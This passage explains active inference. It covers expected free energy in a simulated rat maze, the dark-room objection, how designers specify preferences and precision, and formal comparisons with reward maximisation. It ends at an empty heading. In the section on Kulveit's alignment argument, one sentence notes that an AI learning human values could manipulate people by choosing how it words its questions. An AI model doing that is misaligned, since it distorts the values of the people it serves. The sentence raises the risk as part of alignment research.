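The probability of a policy is proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)-F(\pi)}$. F(π) is the policy's variational free energy, which is high if the policy fits badly with what the agent has observed so far. Before the rat's first move, F(π) is the same for every policy.

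### Why the rat visits the cue first

Without novelty, the formula can be rearranged into two terms that are easier to interpret:

$$G_t(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P^*(o_t)\big] - I(s_t;\, o_t)$$

The first is the expected utility of the outcome, where utility is the log preference of 3, −3 or 0. The second, I, is the information that the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. Both are measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Two equally likely food locations give ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty. The cue removes all of it, so seeing the cue is worth 0.69 nats.

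The table gives the scores for the first move, without a constant of 3.77 that is the same for every option.

| First move | Expected utility | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| To the left or right arm | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 | 0.595 | −0.595 |
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rat also learns where the food is by visiting an arm, but what it finds there is misleading 2% of the time. This ambiguity makes the arm's score worse by 0.098 nats, so the cue scores better.

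The score for visiting the cue doesn't include the value of the food it will help the rat find. The rat scores each policy as a fixed sequence of moves before it has seen the cue, so "cue, then left" has the same 50% chance of ending in an empty arm as "left, then stay." "Cue, then stay at the cue" scores best because the formula counts the same information twice. This does no harm, since the rat plans again after every move.

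Friston and colleagues allow ten such sequences. If the agent adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same move, the cue gets 50%, staying in the centre 25% and each arm 12%. The rat goes to the cue. If the cue points left, there is nothing more to find out. The left arm now has an expected utility of 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 and the right arm has −2.88, so the rat goes left.

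In the simulation, the food changed sides in the first few of 32 trials, then stayed on one side. The rat visited the cue first for about 20 trials, then began to go straight to the food. This switch did not require anyone to add an exploration bonus or decide when to remove it. A rat that is 95% sure of the location would gain only 0.20 nats of information from the cue, while the more likely arm has an expected utility of 2.59.

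The order of the visits still depends on the designer's numbers. If an empty arm counted as −0.5 instead of −3, entering an arm blindly would have an expected utility of 1.25 per step, or 2.5 over two moves, and the rat would do so. Going to the cue first would yield 2.93, but the rat would miss this better plan because it scores fixed sequences of moves. Sophisticated inference, a later method that plans recursively, addresses this problem.

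### The dark-room objection

The 2009 paper reports that friends and colleagues invariably asked why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. According to the paper, this describes going to bed quite well, but nobody can stay in bed forever. Sooner or later the agent will be dehydrated or short of sugar, which are surprising states.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston's main reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. Sensations in a dark room vary little, so their entropy H(s) is low for every agent, but an agent minimises H(s | m), its average surprise given its model m. In a dark room, this is low for a cave animal, whose model predicts darkness, and high for an animal whose model predicts daylight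 and food. The centre of the maze is like a dark room, because a rat that stays there knows exactly what it will see. But a rat that knows where the food is will go to it, because its preferences assign a probability of 46% to finding food on that side and only 2.3% to sitting in the centre.

Thornton suspects this reply is circular. If the model can be anything, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some model. He imagines camera robots at a football match that calculate probabilities in different ways. One sees a pink blob and crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper image. Another accepts any image made of blobs and does nothing. A third ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The last recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, selects among the models. Clark accepts much of this but doubts that the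 principle alone can explain why a given creature has the model it does.

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020, arguing that the usual replies could make the theory untestable. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues respond that an agent planning far ahead minimises expected free energy and therefore seeks information, so it will leave the room to explore even if this temporarily increases its prediction errors. They also concede a good part of the criticism by saying that the broader free energy principle is a framework, not a testable hypothesis, and that only specific models built on it make predictions.

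The reply works for someone building an agent, but keeping the agent out of the dark room then depends on the preference distribution. Curiosity helps only while the agent has something left to learn. A cleaning robot that already knows its building, and whose only preference is to see no dirt, could satisfy that preference by staying in the dark.

### Four ways to specify one goal

Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how a designer should specify preferences. They tested four ways of doing so on a very simple navigation task, in which an agent has to get from the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid without obstacles to the bottom right corner. The agent can see which square it is in but has to learn what its four actions do. An episode has five time steps, which allow four moves, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. Six of them reach the goal,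 one for each order of two moves right and two moves down.

In this experiment, the agent's preferences were probability distributions over squares. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several according to their distance from the target. The agent also had either one distribution for the whole episode, centred on the final goal, or a separate one for each step, which together marked out a path. The researchers call this use of intermediate goals "goal shaping". They trained 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

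| Preferences | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All 10 agents in every episode from episode 8 on |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn; below 100% in several episodes even after episode 17 |
| Soft, final goal only | Slower still; a sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, final goal only | Much the same, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

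Without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals were at the goal 15% of the time, and agents with hard goals 14.2%. These figures appear to count time steps. The goal is four moves away, so an agent can be there for at most one step in five, and the figures would correspond to about 75% and 71% of episodes. The difference is too small to mean much with only 10 agents of each kind.

Agents that had only the final goal sometimes scored failing policies better than successful ones because of the risk term. For example, a hard goal might give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. If the agent is certain that it will be on a wrong square, the risk for that step is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. If it gives each square a probability of 1/9, the risk is only 1.91, because a flat distribution is closer to the preferred one than a peak in the wrong place is. A familiar policy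 that reaches the goal on the fourth move includes three steps on wrong squares, for a total risk of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. An unfamiliar policy has a total risk of 4 × 1.91 = 7.6, even if it leads nowhere near the goal.

The variational free energy F partly corrects this, since it is high for policies whose consequences the agent cannot predict. It also helps that the agents choose each move by adding up the probabilities of all policies that recommend it, as the rat did above, and the six successful policies all begin with a move right or down. Torresan and colleagues note that the misleading scores have the benefit of leading the agent to try policies it knows little about. When there are no intermediate goals, they recommend soft goals to limit the problem.

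Hard intermediate goals remove it. If each step's distribution peaks on the next square of the path, the policy that follows this path has a total risk of 0.33 (about 0.08 for each of four steps), far below the 7.6 of an unfamiliar policy. Agents with these goals settled on one route and kept to it, so they learned less about the effects of their actions than agents with only a final goal. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that they might therefore cope better if something blocked a path. That seems likely, but the experiment had no blocked paths.

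The designer's job is therefore much the same as in reinforcement learning. Torresan and colleagues write that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function." A soft goal works like a reward that gives feedback in many states, a hard goal like a reward given only when the agent reaches the goal, and intermediate goals like reward shaping. The designer also decides how strongly the agent should pursue a goal, and later work makes this strength an explicit weight, called precision.

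Intermediate goals lack the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved for potential-based shaping. If the potential were the number of moves left, all six routes would earn the same bonuses. With hard intermediate goals, a route that differs from the designer's path on a single square has a risk about 4.5 higher, even though it reaches the goal just as fast. If the designer marked out a poor path, the agent would prefer it. A good path is easy to draw in a 3 by 3 grid, but Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one may not be feasible in more complex environments.

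Larger active inference systems often include the environment's ordinary reward among the agent's observations and treat high rewards as the preferred observations. Someone still has to write that reward. Under certain conditions, minimising expected free energy then amounts to maximising the reward.

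## Goal hierarchies weighted by precision, from 2012

Most of the agents described so far had one goal. People usually have several, and some of these are only means to other goals. Someone may stay late at work to meet a deadline, and meet the deadline to be successful. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on group therapy, uses this example to illustrate a theory that William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers, who had trained as a physicist and engineer, explained behaviour as the product of a hierarchy of control loops.

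### Stacked control loops

A car's cruise control is a simple control loop. It measures the speed, subtracts it from the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle according to the difference. It doesn't need to measure the hill or headwind that slowed the car.

In Powers's hierarchy, the output of one loop is the target of the loop below. For example, a delivery robot might be 4 metres along a corridor and have to stop at the 10-metre mark. The upper loop multiplies the remaining 6 metres by 0.5 and passes the result, 3 metres per second, to the lower loop as a target speed. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second, so the lower loop increases the motor power. If a ramp slows the robot, the lower loop adds more power without any change to the upper loop. The target speed falls to 0.5 metres per second at the 9-metre mark and to 0 at the 10-metre mark.

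*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes how Powers applied this to the body. The lowest loops, in the spinal cord, control muscle length and tendon tension and react fastest. Higher loops control slower, more abstract quantities, such as the configuration of the whole arm, which they compute from lower-level perceptions. Powers demonstrated the principle but gave no strict rules for building such a hierarchy.

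He did devise a test to find out what an organism is controlling. An experimenter gently disturbs a variable and watches whether the organism's actions cancel the disturbance. Richard Marken, in his foreword to *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), considers it a new research method for psychology. The test would also work on the robot. Someone who pushed the robot back a metre and saw it return to the 10-metre mark would learn something about its goal without reading its code.

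Two upper loops may push the same lower loop toward different targets. Powers's theory combines their outputs in a weighted sum, and the weights change gradually through reorganisation. Active inference gave such weights a statistical meaning and let them change from moment to moment. Whether this improves on Powers's theory is debatable. In an online discussion of his book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, one reader suspected that Friston's version adds "burdensome details," because it requires targets to take a form that Powers's theory merely allows.

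### Dopamine as precision

In active inference, a signal's influence depends on its precision, or inverse variance, so less noisy signals count for more.

Neuroscientists often interpret bursts of dopamine as reward prediction errors, the quantity that Gershman wants agents to maximise. The 2009 paper on the car and the hill had suggested that dopamine might encode the precision of errors instead. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* (Friston, Shiner and colleagues, 2012) modelled this idea. Its simulated agent makes a sequence of movements in response to cues, and dopamine sets the precision of those cues. When the order of the cues changes, the agent must switch to a new sequence. With too little dopamine, it gives the cues little weight against its expectations and has trouble switching. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, show similar perseveration.

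Friston and colleagues also object that reward is a circular explanation, since researchers identify rewards by the behaviour rewards are supposed to explain. This objection gives little reason to prefer active inference, because a preference distribution that researchers infer from behaviour is circular in the same way. The model kept precision fixed within each simulation.

In later models the agent infers precision. *The anatomy of choice* (2013) simulates a game of 16 trials in which a player can accept a low offer or wait for a high one, at the risk that the offer disappears. In one run the offer disappears after the fourth trial. The agent's precision over its policies then drops, along with its simulated dopamine, because no policy can now achieve anything. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (2015) extends the idea to hierarchies, where precision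 determines which level dominates.

### Goals from one hierarchy, weights from another

Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018), in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, combined these ideas in a theory of how people pursue goals. Their example is a diner deciding whether to have dessert. At the lowest level, the sight of cake prompts the diner to reach for it. The next level holds general knowledge, such as the rule that waiters bring the food or the fact that the diner is on a diet. The top level holds particular circumstances, such as whether today is buffet day or the diner's birthday.

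At each level, Pezzulo and colleagues separate how to reach a goal from how much it matters, and assign the two to different hierarchies. In the control hierarchy, a higher goal such as "dining in a restaurant" sets a series of lower ones, such as reading the menu and calling the waiter. The motivational hierarchy sets the precision of the goals at each level. If the diner's diet takes priority, the preference for sweet tastes loses precision and the preference for signs of a healthy choice gains it. On a birthday, the reverse may happen. The diner knows how to order cake in either case, so a change of priorities requires no new skills.

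Lower levels also send information about their progress upward, and progress raises the precision of the policies that produced it. Pezzulo and colleagues use this feedback to explain why a task can be hard to start and then hard to give up, even when the reward is small. Gershman's progress signal would have nearly the opposite effect, since it shrinks as success becomes predictable.

The theory fits a wide range of findings about the brain, but that is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The only simulation in *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the waiting game, has no explicit hierarchy. The paper lists as an open question whether the scheme could help people design artificial agents.

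### Three uses of precision

Researchers apply the word "precision" to policies, goals and sensory evidence, and a change in precision has different effects in each case.

For policies, precision is a factor γ that multiplies the expected free energy G:

$$P(\pi_i) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma G(\pi_j)}}$$

If two policies have expected free energies of 1 and 2, the better one gets a probability of 50% at γ = 0, 73% at γ = 1 and 98% at γ = 4. Raising γ makes the agent more decisive but doesn't change which policy scores best.

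The precision of a goal determines how much a miss costs. If a preference distribution is a bell curve around a target g with precision Π, an outcome x adds Π(x − g)²/2 to the agent's cost. Missing by 2 therefore costs 2 at precision 1 and 8 at precision 4. An agent with several such goals does best at their weighted average:

$$x^* = \frac{\sum_i \Pi_i\, g_i}{\sum_i \Pi_i} = \frac{1 \times 0 + 4 \times 10}{1 + 4} = 8$$

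Here the targets are 0 and 10, with precisions 1 and 4. Swapping the precisions moves the result from 8 to 2, so unlike γ, these weights change what the agent aims for. Compromise suits a room's temperature better than a delivery, because a parcel left 8 metres along a 10-metre corridor reaches neither end. The costs also add up to a single total, so it is unclear how far the scheme differs from a scalar reward.

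With sensory evidence, precision determines how far an observation moves a belief. If the robot believes it is at 4 metres with precision 1, and a sensor with precision 4 reads 6 metres, its new estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{1 \times 4 + 4 \times 6}{1 + 4} = 5.6$$

The arithmetic is the same as for goals, but a sensor's precision has a correct value. If the sensor's errors have a variance of 0.25, its precision is 4, and tests will show that a designer who entered 100 was wrong. No test of the sensor or the corridor could show that a goal should have a precision of 4, because a goal's precision represents how much someone wants it.

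### Strength and certainty

A precise preference is a strong one. Torresan and colleagues distinguish hard goals from soft ones in this sense, by how strongly the agent wants to reach them. An agent with a hard goal may have no information about whether it is the right goal. Pezzulo and colleagues blur the distinction between strength and confidence when they write of the "precision or confidence" that can be placed in preferred outcomes.

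The difference is easy to miss because the numbers can be identical. For example, a robot might position a lamp for two people, at desks 0 and 10 metres along a wall. The person at the far desk needs the light four times as much, so with precisions of 1 and 4 the lamp goes to 8 metres. If instead only one person needs the lamp, and the robot is 80% sure that it belongs at the far desk, the best position is again 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 metres, provided the penalty for a mistake grows with the square of the distance. But this second robot should ask which desk the person meant and then take the lamp all the way there, whereas the first has nothing to ask because it already knows what both people want.

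An active inference agent can represent the second case by treating "which desk the person means" as a hidden state of the world. With probabilities of 20% and 80%, a reliable answer provides 0.50 nats of information on average, so the agent has a reason to ask. Lowering the precision of the goal only weakens the robot's preference about where the lamp ends up, which gives it no reason to ask.

The phrase "confidence-weighted goals" is therefore ambiguous. The weight might be the strength of a preference, the probability that a goal is the right one, or the agent's confidence that its plan will succeed. A designer who gives a goal a low weight because they are unsure about it may expect the agent to be cautious, but find that it is indifferent to the goal. An agent may become more committed as its plan succeeds, but that success is not evidence that anyone still wants the result. A reward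 model may also be uncertain about human judgements, which is different from the strength of a preference.

### Sharper evidence or stronger preferences

In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (October 2026), Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues compared two ways for an agent to respond to an urgent need. It can pay closer attention to the need, or it can want relief more strongly. Their simulated agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with one food tile and one water tile. Hunger and thirst are each measured from 10 (full) to 0 (the lethal limit), and both levels fall by one per step. Drinking restores a third of the thirst scale but puts the agent under water. Its oxygen level, which has a maximum of 6, falls by two per step under water and rises by one per step on land. The agent plans three steps ahead and dies if any need crosses its limit.

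The agent can't observe its needs directly. In the baseline condition, each body signal reports the right level with a probability of 0.65. In the precision condition, this probability is 0.9 for the need the agent believes is most urgent and 0.525 for the other two, so the total is unchanged. These probabilities play the role of precision on sensory evidence, although they aren't inverse variances. In the preference condition, the signals stay at 0.65 and the scores for food and water rise with the agent's estimated hunger and thirst. The precision over policies is 1 throughout.

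Grimbly and colleagues ran every condition on 11 layouts with 8 random seeds each. A run had 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

| Condition | Share of episode survived | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | – |
| Stronger preferences | 0.67 | −0.06 to 0.27 |
| Sharper evidence | 0.83 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 to 0.56 |

Sharper evidence clearly helped, but the effect of preferences alone was uncertain. Giving the preference rule the true levels of hunger and thirst didn't change survival, so poor perception doesn't explain the difference. However, the comparison was somewhat uneven because oxygen recovers by itself on land and has no tile of its own, so the agent could attend to it but had no direct way to prefer it.

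Preferences seemed to help on the five layouts where the baseline did worst (+0.36) and to hurt on the other six (−0.11). This pattern did not hold on 72 new layouts, which the researchers tested using an analysis they had fixed before seeing the results. The effect was −0.008 on the hardest third, +0.059 on the middle third and +0.190 on the easiest. Many of the hard layouts may have been impossible to survive. On 51 of the 72, the baseline agent had survived for about 10 steps in preliminary runs, which is how long hunger takes to fall from 10 to 0. Over all 72 layouts, stronger preferences raised survival by 0.080 on average. Sharper evidence also raised survival, and the two together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

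On the original layouts, stronger preferences kept the most endangered need further from its limit, by 5% of its range, while sharper evidence had no clear effect on this distance. Agents with stronger preferences also experienced fewer levels of need. Their learned model of the body was slightly better for the levels they had visited but worse overall, because they had hardly seen the rest. For example, an agent that always eats early learns little about being very hungry. The agents with hard intermediate goals in the grid experiment had also learned less about their environment.

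These results mean that an agent that neglects an important goal may need better information about how urgent the goal is, rather than a stronger preference for it. Designers can't distinguish these two problems by survival figures alone, so Grimbly and colleagues recommend also measuring the agent's uncertainty and the range of states it visits.

### When precision is set wrongly

In *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) review what happens when different precisions are too high or too low. In one of their own models, a simulated arm points at whichever of three targets lights up. One level tracks which target is lit, the level below plans a sequence of hand positions, and the lowest moves the arm. When they lowered the precision over policies, the arm stayed somewhere in the middle because no target stood out enough. When they weakened the link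 between the top two levels, the arm eventually reached each new target, but the plan was very slow to change. When they raised the precision of sensory evidence, the arm moved fairly normally but had greatly exaggerated reflexes.

High sensory precision can also prevent movement in models of this kind, because a goal is a prediction and sensory evidence can override it. Suppose an arm rests at 0 centimetres and the agent predicts that it is at 10. If the prediction has precision 1 and the sensation has precision 4, the agent's estimate settles at 2, leaving little reason to move. With the precisions reversed, the estimate is 8 and the arm moves to match it. Limanowski and colleagues argue that the brain must therefore reduce the precision of body sensations to start a movement. This is supported by measurements showing that brain responses to touch and nerve stimulation are weaker during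 movement. The mechanism shows a drawback of expressing goals as expectations, since the goal can weaken when the agent notices that it hasn't yet succeeded, whereas a scalar reward would stay the same.

Too much precision at a low level can have the same effect as a weak signal from above. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that overtraining makes low-level routines so precise that higher goals no longer influence them, and they connect this to habits and compulsions. The two faults look alike because the weighted average depends only on the ratio of the precisions, so targets with precisions of 1 and 4 give the same result as targets with precisions of 0.25 and 1. A diner who keeps eating cake despite a diet may therefore have either an overly precise habit or a dieting goal with too little precision.

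### Kulveit on human values

Some AI safety researchers use predictive hierarchies to describe the people whose values an AI is supposed to serve. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), Jan Kulveit proposes that evolution inserted fixed expectations into the brain's hierarchy, such as not being hungry or having a certain social status. In his account, each expectation works like a small agent that tracks one abstract variable and creates a need for action when the variable is off target. These parts compete and bargain, and the person's behavior is the outcome. Each part might have a utility function even if the person as a whole doesn't.

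If this is right, an AI that tries to learn a person's values faces at least two problems. First, beliefs and wants are hard to separate, since someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure. Second, the wording of a question may determine which part of the person answers it, so an AI could manipulate the person by choosing the wording.

Kulveit assigned probabilities to the steps of this argument: 0.95 to the claim that perception works by prediction, 0.6 to active inference as a basic design of the brain, and 0.8 to the idea of competing parts. He gave only 0.1 to Friston's account of motivation being complete, which is why he added the inserted expectations.

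One commenter accepted most of the conclusions but not the argument for them. Some versions of active inference exactly reproduce the maximisation of expected utility, so the framework alone doesn't predict that people will depart from maximising it. The idea of competing parts also works without any theory of prediction. The same commenter doubted that the theory explains curiosity, since people often seek out surprises. That objection is weaker against agents that minimise expected free energy, because these agents value information. The commenter suggested testing whether animals act to confirm their predictions by telling an animal, through false feedback, that it is doing worse than it is, and then correcting the feedback. An animal that wanted to be right would return to the worse result it had believed in.

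### Ngo on goals as control processes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, brought control loops back into the discussion in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on fairly simple features. Ngo calls this "global but shallow." A goal-model is a detailed picture of how someone wants things to be, which he calls "local but deep." An architect with a cathedral in mind can see what to change next, even if they can't score every possible cathedral or weigh a chance of one against a chance of another. Similarly, a rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

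This works best close to the goal. A student who wants to run a large company can't steer directly toward that and must first choose between plans. Ngo argues that the criteria for such choices come from another control process, in which people maintain an identity such as "I'm a good person." The outermost loop would then maintain a self-image, like the goal of being successful at the top of Powers's hierarchy. Ngo notes that people also protect an identity by avoiding evidence against it. Any loop that controls a perception has this weakness, because a false perception can match the loop's target as well as a true one.

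Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and readers found several gaps. One asked where identities come from. The reply was that new identities fit earlier ones, and the earliest ultimately depend on what once produced chemical rewards in the brain. Reward therefore still shapes the goals in this account, although an established identity can persist through a lot of punishment. Another reader pointed out that plans also change from the bottom up; for example, someone who can't find a flight to Chicago may reconsider the trip. Pezzulo and colleagues allow for this by having lower levels send feedback to higher ones, but Ngo's sketch doesn't explain how it would work.

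A third reader described an agent that acts purely by prediction, using a decision transformer, which is a model trained on records of behaviour such as Atari games. Given the information that the player eventually wins, the model predicts the player's next action, and the agent takes that action. This works fairly well without a reward function when the agent acts. But the model's predictions can rely on things that accompany winning rather than cause it, and it doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to win. Its choice also depends on its implicit prediction of its own later actions. If it predicts that it will play the next moves badly, it may avoid an opening that would win with good play. The same reader said that fully correcting this last fault amounts to searching through possible sequences of future actions, which can take a lot of computation.

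## How far preferred outcomes differ from rewards: results since 2020

A decision transformer acts by assuming that the player wins and predicting what such a player would do. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already built a more general method, control as inference, on a similar idea, and it uses a reward. This raises a problem for active inference, which its supporters often present as a way to do without a reward. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still states that active inference "does not require an explicit reward function." Since 2020, several researchers have examined that claim mathematically by asking whether an agent with preferred outcomes would behave differently from an agent with a suitable reward.

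### Reward as a log-probability

Control as inference adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to every time step, for whether the agent acted optimally. The probability of a "yes" depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

$$P(\text{optimal} \mid s, a) = e^{r(s,a)}$$

The reward is therefore the logarithm of a probability, so it must be 0 or negative. A reward of 0 gives a probability of 100%, −1 gives 37%, and −3 gives 5%. The agent assumes that the answer is "yes" at every step and infers which actions it probably took. If two routes whose outcomes are certain have total rewards of −2 and −3 and were equally likely beforehand, the agent gives the better one a probability of 73%.

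A naive version of this inference leads an agent to take reckless gambles. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has an equal chance of 0 and −10, for a much worse average of −5. The probability of a "yes" is 0.37 for the safe action and 0.50 for the gamble, so an agent that assumes a "yes" will infer that it probably gambled and was lucky. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to let the agent revise its beliefs about its own actions but not about how the world responds to them. The agent then maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied, as does soft actor-critic, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

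### Two places to put a goal

Unlike control as inference, active inference has no variable for optimality. It puts the agent's preferences in its prior, which is what the agent expects to observe before it has any evidence. If a robot's goal is to reach a desk, control as inference has it predict accurately where each action leads and then condition on success, meaning it assumes that it reached the desk. Active inference instead biases the robot's predictions toward ending up there. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), a doctoral thesis, attributes the difference between the two frameworks to this choice between priors and conditioning.

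Whether goals go in the prior or the likelihood, the part of the model that links states to observations, affects how agents explore. Millidge and colleagues show that putting goals in the prior gives the agent a reason to seek information, while control as inference only makes its actions more random. Control as inference does, however, keep the agent's beliefs about the world separate from its preferences. Millidge and colleagues also found that moving an active inference agent's preferences from the prior to the likelihood made its objective identical to that of control as inference in a fully observable environment. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control and derives an equivalent of active inference.

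These results suggest that the claim about explicit rewards is mostly a matter of wording. The log preferences that guided the rat in the maze, 3 for food and −3 for an empty arm, function as rewards. Active inference may still be distinct in how it combines these preferences with uncertainty.

### When active inference earns the most reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, asked when an active inference agent would choose the same actions as an ideal reward maximiser. They first turned a reward function R into a preference distribution:

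$$P^*_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

A larger β makes the goal harder, in the earlier sense of hard and soft goals. If the desk has a reward of 1 and the only other room has a reward of 0, the desk gets a preference of 73% at β = 1, 90% at β = 2.2 and 99.995% at β = 10.

The action sequence with the lowest expected free energy provably also has the highest expected reward under three conditions: the agent knows how likely each action is to change the world in each way, it infers the current state exactly, and β grows without limit. If several sequences earn the same reward in a fully observable environment, the agent picks the one that leads to the widest range of possible future states.

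Even then, an agent that scores only fixed sequences of actions can miss a better plan that depends on what it sees along the way. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard scheme is guaranteed to match the ideal reward maximiser only when it plans one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, which works out the best response to each possible situation, matches it over any finite number of steps.

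The conditions are demanding because practical agents usually have to learn how the world works and approximate their beliefs. The proof does not establish how much reward they then lose. It also achieves agreement by making the preferences so strong that nothing else counts.

### Wei's comparison at ordinary preference strengths

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compared the two kinds of agent without this limit. Wei rewrites expected free energy, leaving out novelty, as a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs:

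$$R(b, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P^*(o')\big] + IG(b, a)$$

Here b is the agent's belief about the hidden state, o′ is the next observation, and IG is the information the agent expects to gain from it. Active inference therefore has a scalar reward if a belief can count as a state.

The comparison involves three agents that all update their beliefs as they act. The ideal agent maximises the expected log preference and plans knowing that it can react to what it sees. A naive agent has the same reward but plans as if it will see nothing more. The active inference agent plans the same way as the naive agent but receives a bonus for information. Wei proposes that this bonus partly makes up for planning as if it could not react to new observations.

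The main theorem sets upper limits on how much reward the other two agents can lose relative to the ideal one. The limits share a term for how far each plan falls short, and differ in the part that depends on information:

$$\text{naive: } \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon \qquad \text{active inference: } \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

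In these formulas, γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest size of the reward, ε is the average information gain per step, and C is a limit on how much more often an agent enters a situation than the ideal agent does. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bonus lowers this part of the limit by 11%, from 90(C + 1)ε to 80(C + 1)ε. With γ = 0.99, where the agent looks much further ahead, the bonus lowers it by only 1%, from 9,900(C + 1)ε to 9,800(C + 1)ε.

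A lower cap on the possible loss doesn't prove that an agent will do better on any particular task. The theorem also assumes that both agents gain at least 2 nats of information at every step, which is like narrowing seven or eight equally likely possibilities down to one. The rat's maze offers only 0.69 nats of information in total. Wei calls the assumption conservative and notes that in many environments uncertainty soon disappears, after which the three agents hardly differ. The result is more convincing as an explanation of what the information bonus is for than as a guarantee of performance.

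The bonus can also do harm. An agent that uses sophisticated inference already accounts for how information will help it earn reward later, so the bonus counts the value of that information a second time. Wei shows that hardening the preferences by a factor λ is equivalent to dividing the bonus by λ. Suppose a cleaning robot can either finish a room, which is worth 0.3 more in reward, or look into a cupboard and gain 0.69 nats of information. At λ = 1 it looks into the cupboard, but at λ = 10 the bonus is only 0.069, so it finishes the room. The designer still has to find a λ that makes the agent curious enough to do the job without distracting it from the job.

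### Matching a distribution or maximising a score

One difference remains even when an agent knows its environment perfectly. Suppose a robot can leave a parcel at the desk or in the mailroom, and its designer gives these outcomes preferences of 0.9 and 0.1. Route A ends at the desk 80% of the time and in the mailroom otherwise. Route B always ends at the desk. The robot knows these odds and will see where the parcel ends up, so only the risk term of its expected free energy matters:

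$$\text{Risk}(A) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.044 \qquad \text{Risk}(B) = 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.9} = 0.105$$

A reward maximiser whose reward is the log preference would add up ln 0.9 and ln 0.1, weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

| Route | Risk (lower is better) | Expected log preference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A: desk 80% of the time | 0.044 | −0.545 |
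| B: desk every time | 0.105 | −0.105 |

The active inference robot chooses route A, which sends a fifth of the parcels to the mailroom, because an agent that matches a distribution treats a preference of 0.9 for the desk as a target share. The reward maximiser chooses route B, which sends every parcel to the desk. B is better if the designer wrote 0.9 to express a strong wish for the desk, but A comes closer if the designer wanted one parcel in ten to go to the mailroom.

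*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls the two aims a divergence objective and an evidence objective. They differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.50 nats for route A and 0 for route B. Minimising divergence means scoring well on the preferences while also keeping the outcomes varied. In one simulation, the desired distribution had two peaks, centred on 1 and 4. The evidence agent concentrated all its predictions very narrowly at the most desired value, while the divergence agent reproduced both peaks.

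The entropy also produces the agent's curiosity. On route A, the robot doesn't know where the parcel will end up, and finding out counts as a gain of 0.50 nats. So the robot gets credit for resolving uncertainty that it created by choosing A. If the variation came from a faulty camera that misreported 20% of deliveries, the ambiguity term would cancel this credit and route B would score better.

Millidge and colleagues suggest that divergence objectives explain probability matching, which psychologists observe in games of chance. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse one about 10% of the time, even though they would win more by never choosing it. The explanation works only if the player's preferences are about the options themselves. If the preferences were instead about winning and losing, a player who preferred a mix of 90% wins and 10% losses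 could get exactly that by always choosing the better option.

Stronger preferences shrink the difference between the two objectives. In the parcel example, B has the lower risk once the preference for the desk exceeds about 0.924. At 0.99, the risk is 0.429 for A and 0.010 for B. The robot would still prefer a route that fails once in a hundred deliveries, but that matters much less than preferring one that fails once in five. In the limit that Da Costa and colleagues studied, the preference for the desk is 100% and the two objectives agree.

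### A reward that changes during learning

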